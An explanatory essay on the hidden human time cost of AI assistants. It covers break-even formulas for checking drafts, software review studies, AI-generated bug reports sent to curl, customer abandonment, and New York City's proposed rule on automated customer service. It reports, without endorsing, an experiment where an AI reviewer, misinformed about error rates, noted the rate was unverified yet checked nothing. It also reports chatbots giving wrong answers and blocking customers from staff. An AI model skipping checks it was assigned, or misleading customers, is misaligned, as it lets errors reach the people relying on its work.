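Some people whom customer service departments have moved into new roles now check what an assistant has written. The same job exists wherever an assistant drafts a reply, a report or software and an employee decides whether to use it. Producing the draft takes very little human time, but reading and correcting it takes more. If the reader misses an error, a colleague or customer who gained nothing from the quick draft may have to deal with it.

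### When to stop the clock

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes two hypothetical analysts who each have to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a task that takes 90 minutes by hand. Both use an assistant. The first compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes.

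The second analyst saves an extra 28 minutes if we stop timing at handover, but their brief still contains two wrong figures. The saving is real only if somebody can later find and correct both errors, and undo anything that depended on them, in less than 28 minutes.

Lijo, an independent researcher who also works on AI software, proposes measuring two things:

time saved = 1 − (average staff time with the assistant / average staff time without it)

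extra escaped errors = share of finished work with an error when staff use the assistant − the same share when they don't

Staff time runs from receiving the task to handing over the result, so it includes checking and repairs. An auditor then inspects finished work from both groups without knowing which group produced it. The comparison needs a group without the assistant because people make mistakes too. If the assistant catches some of those mistakes, the second number can fall below zero.

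If the assistant saves time and lets through no extra errors, there is nothing to weigh up. If it saves time but adds errors, Lijo calculates how expensive an error has to be before the tool stops paying:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra escaped errors per task

Suppose an assistant saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks. Over a hundred tasks, staff save 1,800 minutes, so the organisation breaks even if each extra error takes up 600 minutes of staff time. At 200 minutes per error, the organisation still gains 12 minutes per task, but at 900 it loses nine.

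Health economists use the same kind of ratio to compare treatments. With it, researchers don't have to put one price on every mistake, which would be hopeless because a wrong colour on a slide and a wrong figure in a board paper have little in common. The ratio also avoids a fault in a benchmark that Lijo proposed in April 2026 and has now withdrawn. That benchmark added a penalty for redoing bad drafts to times that already included the redoing.

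Escaped errors are rare, so a small trial measures them imprecisely. Suppose 200 tasks in each group show error rates of 5% and 2%. The difference is three points, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. The true break-even point could be as low as 270 minutes, or the assistant might not be adding errors at all.

### How much checking is worth the time

Lijo also models how long a sensible worker would spend checking a draft. Looking for an error has diminishing returns. If a draft contains one, the worker needs κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). An error costs R minutes to repair before handover and c minutes if it escapes. Checking pays only if the assistant's error rate is above a threshold:

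threshold = κ / (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. At that error rate, a minute of checking saves one minute of later trouble on average, so checking has no net benefit.

Above the threshold, the worker keeps checking until the chance that a draft contains an undetected error has dropped to 0.85%. The same share of drafts therefore goes out with an error whether the assistant gets 5% of them wrong or 20%, because the worker checks the worse assistant for longer. A better assistant makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its error rate falls below the threshold and its drafts should no longer be checked. Making errors easier to find does improve accuracy. If the assistant halves the search time by putting the source beside each figure, the threshold and the share of drafts with undetected errors both fall to 0.42%.

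All this assumes the worker knows the error rate. The next table applies Lijo's formulas to an assistant that gets 20% of drafts wrong, comparing a worker who knows this with one who believes the figure is 2%.

| Minutes per task | Knows the error rate | Thinks errors are ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 16 | 4 |
| Repairs before handover | 2 | 1 |
| Later cost of escaped errors | 5 | 51 |
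| Total | 23 | 56 |

The second worker finishes checking and repairs in less than a third of the time, and a manager who looks only at handover times would praise them. But their total is more than twice as high, because 8.5% of the drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. Too much suspicion does less harm, since a worker who thought errors were ten times more common than they are would waste only about seven minutes per task.

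A worker could reasonably stop checking once the error rate is below the threshold. But to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, someone first has to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

The model assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, that the worker never mistakes something correct for an error, and that the worker decides in advance how long to look. When Lijo tried other assumptions about how quickly people find errors, the escape rate no longer stayed constant, though over-trust still never slowed the work down or made it more accurate. The model gives no value to the worker's other tasks, whereas in Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model each minute of review takes more away from other work when there is a backlog. It also assumes, optimistically, that the worker cares about the later harm from an error as much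 as the person who suffers it.

### The experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model on software. One AI model drafted briefs like the analysts', using company filings published after its training, and another reviewed them. The experimenter planted one wrong figure in a fixed share of the drafts. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time, and a full check took nine lookups. Its instructions told it to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

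When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as predicted, but the increase was abrupt. In 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all of the nine lines, and it switched from none to all at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%.

Lijo then planted errors in 30% of drafts and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Under the stated time assumptions, each review saved 21 minutes of checking and caused 135 minutes of later work. Warning the reviewer to treat the 3% rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

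The reviewer was a single AI model following prices written into its instructions, so these results are not direct evidence about people, who get tired, skim, and rarely know what an error will cost. They are more relevant to companies that use one AI to check another. For those companies, the most useful finding may be an incidental one, that the drafting model made no mistakes in 140 briefs apart from the planted errors. The reviewer corrected nothing in that work, yet drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having a stronger model write the briefs alone.

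### When not checking is rational

Better information should correct over-trust, which is a mistaken belief about the assistant. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a problem that remains even when the worker knows exactly how good the AI is. In the paper's model, the worker can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The employer cares more about errors than the worker does, and the worker feels more of the effort.

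In their illustrative example, delegating to the AI without checking benefits the worker but hurts the employer. The worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Getting it right rather than wrong is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer. Doing the task by hand takes three points of effort from the worker, and the employer bears 30% of that. If the worker delegates without checking, they lose 1.4 points from the ten-percentage-point drop in accuracy but save three points of effort, for a net gain of 1.6. The employer loses 2.6 points and recovers 0.9, for a net loss of 1.7. A worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors has little reason to check, so they will delegate and the employer will be worse off.

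The change can also be sudden. In the basic model, each additional task a worker delegates brings the same gain or loss, so the worker does best by delegating everything or nothing. A slight improvement in the AI can therefore move someone from careful manual work to unchecked delegation. Huang and colleagues find that this switch can lower the quality of some people's work even though the AI is more capable. When they assume that delegation becomes more burdensome as a worker does more of it, the switch becomes gradual but the conflict of interest remains.

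Employers could respond by paying for checking if they can observe it, which makes unchecked delegation less common in the model. Observing it may be difficult, because it is easier to log that someone opened a source document than that they read it.

### Choosing what to check

Both models treat drafts as interchangeable, but a reviewer who can tell which parts are doubtful doesn't need to check everything equally. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tests how far an assistant can help reviewers identify the doubtful parts in regulated finance. It covers six kinds of document work, including extracting the terms of a fund, screening names against a list and reconciling balances. Ahuja ran four AI models on them in three set-ups, three times each.

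Of the 72 combinations, 57 got everything right in at least one demonstration. Only 32 met a stricter standard of 99% accuracy, the same answer on repeated runs, genuine quotations from the source and, where the tool stated its confidence, ratings that helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The other 25 would have misled a manager who judged them by one successful demonstration.

Ahuja then calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1%.

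| Set-up | Share a person must review | Kept errors within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant gives only the answer | 100% | 20 of 20 combinations |
| Assistant also cites sources and states its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Assistant then checks its own work | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The reviewer starts with the answers in which the assistant is least confident. Without confidence ratings, the reviewer has no basis for skipping any answer. Ahuja chose the cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, as a firm would have to. Choosing it with hindsight would have put the second figure at a misleadingly good 40%. Self-checking took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up and produced no detectable gain in accuracy.

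These figures are shares of output, and nobody measured how long reviewers took. The half left to review probably also contains the harder cases. Confidence ratings were barely better than guessing for summaries of real filings, scoring 0.52 where 0.5 is chance. The other documents were mostly synthetic and cleaner than real office documents.

The models did best at extracting fixed fields, such as a fund's management fee, where all of them were completely accurate. Ahuja argues that an assistant is worth using for this even if a person checks every field, because checking a number against a page is much quicker than finding it. An assistant saves little time where checking takes nearly as long as deciding, as with many legal judgements.

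An audit can also be wrong. One of Ahuja's answer keys contained an error, so two models lost marks for correct answers. A third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake. Several layers of automatic checks missed the error, and Ahuja noticed it only because the result looked implausible.

### Software: twice as much to review

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the shared code. This leaves a record of who checked what, so software development offers more evidence about review than most other work does.

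*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer before and after adopting AI, removed changes that affected everyone, and attributed a roughly 1.5-fold increase to the developers' own use of the tools.

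Across the company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers did much of the reviewing that humans no longer did.

The shares understate the change because the total grew so much. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review and 39 got a written comment. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 at the start. About 99 of those 310 had no human review, and 65 got a comment. Reviewers were doing a greater number of careful reviews, but roughly nine times as many changes went in without a human looking at them.

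After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than others by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The 20% refers to elapsed time, which includes nights and hours when the reviewer was busy with something else, so it doesn't measure time spent reviewing.

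The study found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. They also regard the company as close to a best case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. The study lacks data on how many minutes reviewers spent and a full count of escaped errors, so it can't be used to calculate a break-even cost.

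In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, ran a smaller trial that did measure minutes. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced open-source developers, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Lijo reanalysed the public data and found that fixing the code after review took an average of 14.9 minutes when AI was allowed and 9.7 when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The tools have improved a lot since then. In METR's follow-up in late 2025, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, though METR warned that the selection of developers and tasks could have affected the result.

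Studies of public projects seem to conflict. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, which found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that AI-written pull requests merge faster on average than human ones, even though those from four of the five systems tested attract more comments. They may merge faster partly because some get no review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and that AI systems wrote 72% of the comments on the rest. Some maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, may have read the code without commenting.

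The person who submits AI-written code can take on some of the reviewer's work. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners and found that most did not reject such code on principle. They were more willing to review it if it was small, explained and tested, and if the submitter would take responsibility for it afterwards.

Using AI to review code doesn't necessarily reduce maintainers' work either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using GitHub's AI reviewer with 1,902 who did not. Adopters reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. Contributions from people merged slightly faster, while those from automated accounts, mostly older software that follows fixed rules, merged more slowly. Quick feedback seems to have encouraged people to submit more, much as electronic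 visits led to more appointments, though the increase in human contributions faded after about a month. Maintainers chose whether to adopt the tool, so some may have done so because they expected more work.

### Medicine and office work

An assistant can take up more of a professional's time and still be worth using. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), which Lijo summarises, physicians with access to GPT-4 spent 119 seconds longer on each case and their reasoning scores were 6.5% better. The break-even rule is reversed in such cases, and the assistant is justified if avoiding a mistake is worth more than the extra time per case divided by the drop in the error rate. If two extra minutes per case prevented five mistakes in every hundred cases, avoiding a mistake would have to be worth more than 40 minutes. The trial scored the physicians' reasoning instead of counting errors,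 so the actual break-even point can't be calculated from it.

One clinician in a set of chest X-ray readings, whose results Huang and colleagues use to illustrate their model, shows the opposite pattern. Over 38 cases, the clinician correctly identified every condition in 17 when working alone and in 15 with the AI's output, and took 32% less time per case with the AI. On these figures, the AI would save time overall only if each wrong reading later took up less time than reading about six X-rays. But a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the researchers present the example to show how to fit their model to data, not to test it.

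The clearest example from office work is an experiment with consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), which Lijo also reanalyses. The researchers chose a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time, and those who also received an introduction to writing prompts took 26.2 minutes and were right only 60% of the time. In both cases, GPT-4 saves time overall only if each additional wrong answer takes less than about 48 minutes to put right, which is about 10 minutes longer than doing the task by hand. Most wrong recommendations to a client would take far longer than that to put right.

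On tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants were 25% faster and their work was better. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that people completed professional writing tasks in 40% less time and got grades 18% higher. As far as the graders could see, the time saved did not leave extra work to fix, so these results count against the idea that every minute an assistant saves has to be spent elsewhere.

Review still limits how large the saving can be. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, an expert typically takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review somebody else's attempt. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's work 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every draft and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average task takes 360 minutes, or 1.12 times as fast as working alone. OpenAI's announcement said that models could do such tasks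 about 100 times faster, a figure that leaves out the review.

Newer models will produce more acceptable drafts. If experts could accept 90% of them, they would finish the task 2.6 times as fast by the same calculation. Even with perfect drafts, the speedup can't exceed about 3.7 times unless the review gets shorter or the expert skips it. The estimate of 1.12 times is probably too pessimistic, because an expert can often repair a bad draft without starting again.

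### Bug reports sent to curl

In all of these examples, an employer could in principle add up the minutes saved and lost, because its own staff save and lose them. It cannot do this when the draft goes to a stranger. The open-source project curl, data-transfer software with billions of installations, has kept an unusually full record of such cases. Anyone may report a suspected security flaw, and a small team has to decide whether it is real.

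In 2025 many of the security reports sent to the curl project were AI-written nonsense. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a blog post by curl maintainer Daniel Stenberg, explains that each report took three or four of the seven team members half an hour to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours in total for a report that might have taken the sender a few minutes. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all of that time. The project was then receiving three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), and most did not identify a security problem.

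The curl team tried to push some of the work back onto the people sending reports. LWN, a news site that covers Linux, reports that the team asked senders to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before senders stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open new accounts. In January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports.

The reports later improved, but the team's workload grew. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg describes them as typically accurate, though too wordy. The team could dismiss an invented crash fairly quickly, but a plausible report may take hours or days to assess, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Many reports describe a genuine bug that poses no security risk, and several people may report the same bug because they use similar tools. Fixing a confirmed flaw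 is usually quick.

For several days in October 2026, the curl project received about ten new reports a day. Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026) records that sorting and answering them took most of a working week. The team had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities by then, so the work was valuable to curl's users, even though the people who submitted the reports did not have to do it. The project also limited each contributor to two open pull requests, partly because some seemed not to understand the changes their AI had written.

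In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that maintainers no longer owe vulnerability reports a quick reply. Valsorda, a former head of security for the programming language Go, reasons that the reports used to earn special treatment because they contained rare knowledge that the sender kept private. Now maintainers and attackers can run the same AI and find the same flaws. The judgement needed to tell which flaws are real is scarce, and a stranger can't supply much of it.

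Stenberg accepts part of this. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, where outsiders can help assess them, as *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains. But Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore AI-written reports, because a real flaw endangers users no matter who or what found it. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because maintainers who stopped answering strangers and ran the AI themselves would still have to assess what it found.

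A sender can do more of that work in advance. The curl project had asked to join a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, and on 5 November the service sent it 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email. Each came with a way to reproduce the problem, and many with a suggested fix (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The service rated 44 of them low in severity and one medium. It also reported 23 ordinary bugs, which the curl team had not analysed two weeks later.

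## Customers' time, and customers who give up

The curl maintainers can estimate how much time a bad report takes them, because they are a small team and spend the hours themselves. A company's customers also do unpaid work when an assistant fails, but each does it alone and nobody adds up the time. Some give up, which makes the company's figures look better than if they had kept trying.

### What the customer does

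Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, recounts an anonymous comment from a resident to New York City's government. The resident had missed a call from a pharmacy. When they called back, they had to shout at an automated phone system for over four minutes before it would take a message, even though the pharmacy's staff had asked for the information. The resident wrote that they would rather have spent three hours in a traffic jam in a hot car, and that they wanted only a voicemail inbox.

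The pharmacy's records may show only a short automated call. A company's records can leave out a lot. Suppose a retailer owes a customer £80, and its assistant wrongly replies that the money has been sent.

| What the customer does | Minutes | Where a record exists |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the help pages | 6 | Website statistics, usually without a name |
| Asks the assistant and rephrases the question twice | 9 | Chat log |
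| Checks a bank statement to see whether the assistant is right | 4 | Nowhere |
| Gives up on the chat and looks for a phone number | 3 | Nowhere |
| Waits in the phone queue | 14 | Phone system |
| Proves their identity again | 2 | Staff record, as part of the call |
| Explains the problem and gets it settled | 8 | Staff record |

The customer spends 46 minutes on the refund and the human agent spends ten. A report on staff time would include only the ten.

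Customers now do some of their searching outside the company. In Gartner's survey of 3,566 customers, described earlier, people were about three times as likely to have used an outside generative AI tool as the company's own chatbot in their latest service contact. If someone spends 15 minutes asking a general-purpose assistant how to reset a router, the company that sold it has no record of that time.

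### Four ways to measure it

Session logs are the cheapest source of data. They record exact times for chats and queues, which makes it possible to add up the hours that callers spend waiting for HMRC. But a customer whose chat window stays open for 20 minutes may have spent 20 frustrating minutes on the chat, or typed for two minutes and done something else for the rest. Each log also covers only one system, so the retailer has to link the chat to the call before it can see that one person spent time on both.

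A follow-up survey can cover the whole problem, including the bank statement and the search for a phone number. But customers answer from memory, and they may remember an annoying wait as longer than it was. Comparing their answers with the logs, where both exist, can partly address this. If customers remember a 14-minute queue as 20 minutes, the retailer has some reason to suspect their other estimates are also too high. A survey sent only to people whose cases have closed will miss many of those who gave up.

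Time diaries, in which people write down what they do as they go, rely less on memory and cover every company at once. But service problems are infrequent. If somebody has one a month, a one-day diary has about a 3% chance of recording it, so a researcher would need thousands of diaries to learn much about any single type of problem.

A company or regulator can also send in test customers with a prepared problem. Of the four methods, only this one lets the investigator know the right answer beforehand, so it is good at catching an assistant that is confidently wrong. Test customers are less useful for studying customers who give up, because the retailer pays them to continue, they don't need the £80, and after a few attempts they know which words get them to a human.

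I expect most companies to start with logs and a small survey, since they already have the logs. Test customers are worth adding for problems where a wrong answer does the most damage.

### The customer effort score

Many companies ask customers to rate their effort instead of estimating the minutes they spent. Dixon, Freeman and Toman introduced the customer effort score in *Stop Trying to Delight Your Customers* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2010). They asked customers how much effort they personally had to put into handling a request, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). In a later version, customers rate how far they agree that the company made it easy to handle their issue.

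The article drew on a survey of more than 75,000 people who had dealt with a company by phone or through self-service. Of those who reported low effort, 94% said they intended to buy again, while 81% of those who had a hard time said they intended to speak badly of the company. The survey also covered some of the work in the table above. In it, 56% of customers said they had to explain their problem again, and 57% said they had to switch from the website to the phone.

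These differences are striking, but they come from intentions that people stated in the same survey as their ratings, and an angry customer is likely to give a bad answer to both questions. De Haan, Verhoef and Wiesel (2015) tested which of several such scores predicted who would actually stay, using data on customers of 93 firms in 18 industries. Customer satisfaction predicted this better than the effort score.

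The score is still useful as a warning. If it worsens in the week after the retailer changes its assistant, somebody should read the transcripts. But it can't go into a human-time account, because a rating of 4 doesn't convert into minutes and people differ in what they consider "high effort".

### Administrative burden and sludge

Researchers who study government have thought about this kind of work for longer than most companies have. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burden of obtaining a public service into three costs. Learning costs come from finding out that a service exists and how to get it, compliance costs from forms, documents and waiting, and psychological costs from stress, stigma and loss of control. The retailer's customer faces all three, but the pharmacy customer is a clearer example of the psychological cost, since a few minutes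 on the phone felt worse than hours in traffic.

Herd and Moynihan also argue that burdens are often a political choice. A government that wants to spend less on a benefit can make it tiresome to claim instead of openly cutting it.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal paperwork, calls this kind of friction "sludge". In *Sludge Audits* (2020), he proposes that public and private organisations regularly measure the sludge they impose and remove what they can't justify. US agencies already estimate the hours their paperwork takes, and the total for 2015 was 9.78 billion. At $20 an hour, that time would be worth about $196 billion.

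An audit of the retailer's refunds would work the same way. Suppose 20,000 people a year go through the process in the table, and each spends 46 minutes on it. That is about 15,300 hours, and if the auditor values an hour at £15, the process costs customers £230,000 a year. Proving their identity again takes up 667 of those hours, worth £10,000. The retailer can then compare that figure with the value of the fraud the second identity check prevents, which may well be higher. Sunstein accepts that some friction is worth having because it stops fraud or protects people from rash decisions.

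The value of an hour is debatable. If the auditor uses each person's wage, wasting a cleaner's time looks cheaper than wasting a lawyer's, so a single rate for everyone seems fairer. Counting only time is a more serious problem. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 customers give up after 15 minutes. They each avoid another 31 minutes, which the audit counts as a total saving of £31,000, even though they have lost £320,000 in refunds between them.

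### When hassle is profitable

The retailer keeps those lost refunds. Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu examine the resulting incentive in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (2019), a theoretical model of a company that handles complaints in tiers. Staff in the first tier can offer only limited compensation. A customer who wants more has to escalate the complaint, which takes time and patience, and some customers have more of these than others.

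A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this can pay. A company owes 100 customers £80 each. To avoid the nuisance of escalating, each customer would pay some amount between nothing and £100, and these amounts are spread evenly across that range. The second tier always pays in full.

| What the first tier may offer | Customers who escalate | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| £80 | 0 | £8,000 |
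| £30 | 50 | £5,500 |
| Nothing | 80 | £6,400 |

With a limit of £30, a customer gains £50 by escalating, so only the 50 people who mind escalating least will do it. They receive £4,000 between them, and the other 50 settle for £1,500. The company saves £2,500 without refusing anybody. Offering nothing saves less, because it gives more people a reason to escalate. £30 is the most profitable limit in this example, so a company that wanted to exploit hassle would prefer an assistant that offers a modest voucher to one that offers only apologies.

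The saving disappears if the 50 people who settled are annoyed enough to leave and each was worth more than £50 in future profit. Dukes and Zhu therefore expect more hassle where customers have few alternatives. They also conclude that a company may profit from creating hassle even when removing it would add nothing to running costs. The tiers also have a more legitimate purpose, which is to discourage weak or dishonest claims and keep expensive staff free for serious ones.

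The model shows that a motive can exist, but not that any particular company acts on it. Samuel Levine, who runs New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, thinks many do. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, quotes his charge that companies have "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints, stymie refunds".

Brinsa reports that the city cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. An honest company with a mediocre chatbot might get these figures, because a disputed bill is harder to resolve than a return and a company has good reasons not to let a chatbot hand out money. So the gap doesn't establish that companies are unhelpful on purpose, even though they gain by being unhelpful about disputed bills.

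Better evidence would come from comparing places where delay saves the company money with places where it costs the company money. Bad software and tight budgets should affect both. If the sales line answers in one minute and the refund line in 30, or if joining takes one click and leaving takes a phone call, incompetence is a less convincing explanation. Managers' responses to proposed fixes are stronger evidence still. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023 over the process for cancelling Prime subscriptions, alleging that employees called it "Iliad", after the long Greek epic, and that executives had resisted making it easier because doing so hurt revenue. Amazon settled in 2025 for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing.

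A process can wear people down without anyone designing it to, as Brinsa points out. Managers only have to count every contact that avoids staff as a success and never ask what happened to the customer. Many cases probably arise this way, rather than from intent or simple incompetence. The effect on customers is the same as if it were deliberate, but the problem should be easier to fix because nobody is defending it.

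### What silence means

As discussed earlier, the containment rate counts people who leave a chat early as successes, so it misses those who gave up while still needing help. These customers can also take up staff time. *Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg, 2023) studied customers who leave a text queue without closing the window. The system still shows them as waiting, so a human agent eventually opens the chat, writes to a customer who has already left and waits for an answer. The paper estimated that 30 to 67% of the customers who abandoned the queue did so silently, and that this reduced the efficiency of the service by 5 to 15%.

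A customer who goes silent after an assistant's answer may have solved the problem. They may also have given up on the £80 (a lost claim), stopped shopping with the retailer (a lost customer), or both. Customers of a tax office or water company usually can't leave, so sales figures would never reveal the failure.

The retailer can check its own accounts to see whether it ever paid the refund, and its sales records to see whether silent customers buy less over the next six months than similar customers who confirmed that the assistant had helped. To learn the rest, it has to ask a random sample of the silent customers.

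The retailer's log from the earlier section on formulas lists 140 people who had a longer chat, said nothing and didn't come back. The retailer's resolution rate was 20% if none of them had solved their problem and 43% if all of them had. Suppose the retailer tries to reach 70 of the 140 and 50 reply. Thirty say the problem is solved, 12 are still waiting for something but have stopped asking, and eight have taken their business elsewhere.

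It is unknown whether the 20 who didn't reply solved their problem. If none did, 30 of the 70 customers called (43%) solved it. If all did, the figure is 50 (71%). Ignoring sampling error, between 60 and 100 of the 140 silent customers therefore got what they needed, and the resolution rate is between 30 and 37%. The 70 short calls cut the uncertainty from 23 percentage points to seven and identified 12 people the retailer can still help.

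Alibaba could have used a follow-up of this kind to find out why customers whose chats the AI finished alone gave such low ratings.

### Who gives up

A process that rewards persistence favours people with time to spare. Brinsa contrasts a customer who can keep trying all afternoon with one who has to fit a refund dispute into a lunch break. The best evidence on who drops out comes from US public benefits, where researchers can see who stops receiving money.

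From 2007, Indiana replaced much of the work of local caseworkers with call centres and online applications in about two thirds of its counties. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compared those counties with the rest, using records on nearly three million recipients. A year after the change, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash welfare and 4% in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Enrolment fell more in poorer counties. People who dropped out at renewal tended to be needier, whereas those who failed to get through a first application tended to be less needy, so an average across both groups would have hidden the harm at renewal.

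Disability benefits show a similar pattern. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the closure of local US Social Security Administration offices where staff helped people apply. The number of disability recipients fell by 16% in the surrounding areas, and it fell most among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

The evidence on language is thinner. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023) that banks' chatbots could fail customers with limited English, but the warning doesn't measure how many gave up. Figures on age that separate people who gave up from people who just prefer the phone seem to be even rarer.

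These studies all concern older technology, and Indiana's system was a notorious failure. A current assistant may be easier to use than a phone line for someone who is deaf, or who writes better in Polish than in English, but it could be worse for someone who finds typing difficult. A company can find out by recording the age, language and disability of customers in its follow-up sample, if they agree to share this information. However, 50 replies would be far too few to compare groups.

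### One bad chat

Customers who give up on an assistant may also avoid it the next time. Gartner's figure of 27% willing to try again comes from a sample of business customers and consumers, and it measures only what people say they would do. Some of the rest will probably use the assistant again when nobody is available by phone, such as late at night. Still, the figure is a reason for a company to launch an assistant on the few kinds of problem it handles well. Gartner analyst Eric Keller recommends this because he puts reliability ahead of breadth.

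Gartner also found that 49% of customers would have been willing to use a chatbot in their latest service contact if the company had provided one, while only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant. Keller attributes the gap to past disappointments. That is probably part of the reason, but the wording of the question suggests that many of these companies also had no chatbot to offer.

### Customers who would rather not talk to anyone

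The 49% are a useful corrective to the rest of this section. An assistant that changes a delivery address at two in the morning saves the customer from having to remember to call later and wait in a queue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a bill described below, calls endless loops of automated replies "chatbot purgatory", but acknowledges that assistants handle routine questions quickly, cheaply and around the clock.

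The strong preference for humans that surveys seem to show often depends on the length of the wait. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. But at most 28% of that group, or less than a quarter of everyone surveyed, would wait longer than five minutes. Most people seem to want a human who is available soon, which many companies don't offer.

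Customers with simple questions would lose time if everyone had to go through a human, as other customers do when everyone has to go through an assistant. Governments that have intervened have mostly left the assistant in place and regulated how customers get from it to a human.

### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026 Levine's department proposed a rule on automated customer service. It covers any system in which technology does all or substantially all of the communicating, including old phone menus as well as new assistants. It applies to any company doing business in the city. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration called it the first of its kind in the country, although California's governor had signed a related law three weeks earlier.

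Under the rule, a business would have to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a human. It would also break the rule if it promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that didn't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or wrong answers.

The proposal doesn't flatly require a human. Instead, if a business offers no route to one, the city presumes that it is breaking the rule, and the business has to prove otherwise. According to Brinsa, the standard route is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. When no staff are available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can offer one of seven alternatives:

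- the hours when staff are available
- a phone number
- a live chat
- a contact form
- a number for text messages
- an email address
- a way to leave a message and request a callback, with a stated time for the reply

The last would have satisfied the pharmacy customer, but the alternatives differ a lot in what they require of people. Telling a customer at 8 p.m. that staff start work at nine requires almost nothing of the business, but the customer has to get in touch again in the morning.

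Businesses would also have to count, at least once a year, how many automated interactions they resolved without a transfer and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Counting both is sensible because a business that keeps customers from reaching its staff may see the second number rise along with the first. Like any short window, the 72-hour limit misses failures that take longer to appear, and the repeat count also misses everyone who gives up. A business that treated every chat without a transfer as resolved would just be reporting its containment rate, so the value of the first count depends heavily on how the final text defines "resolved".

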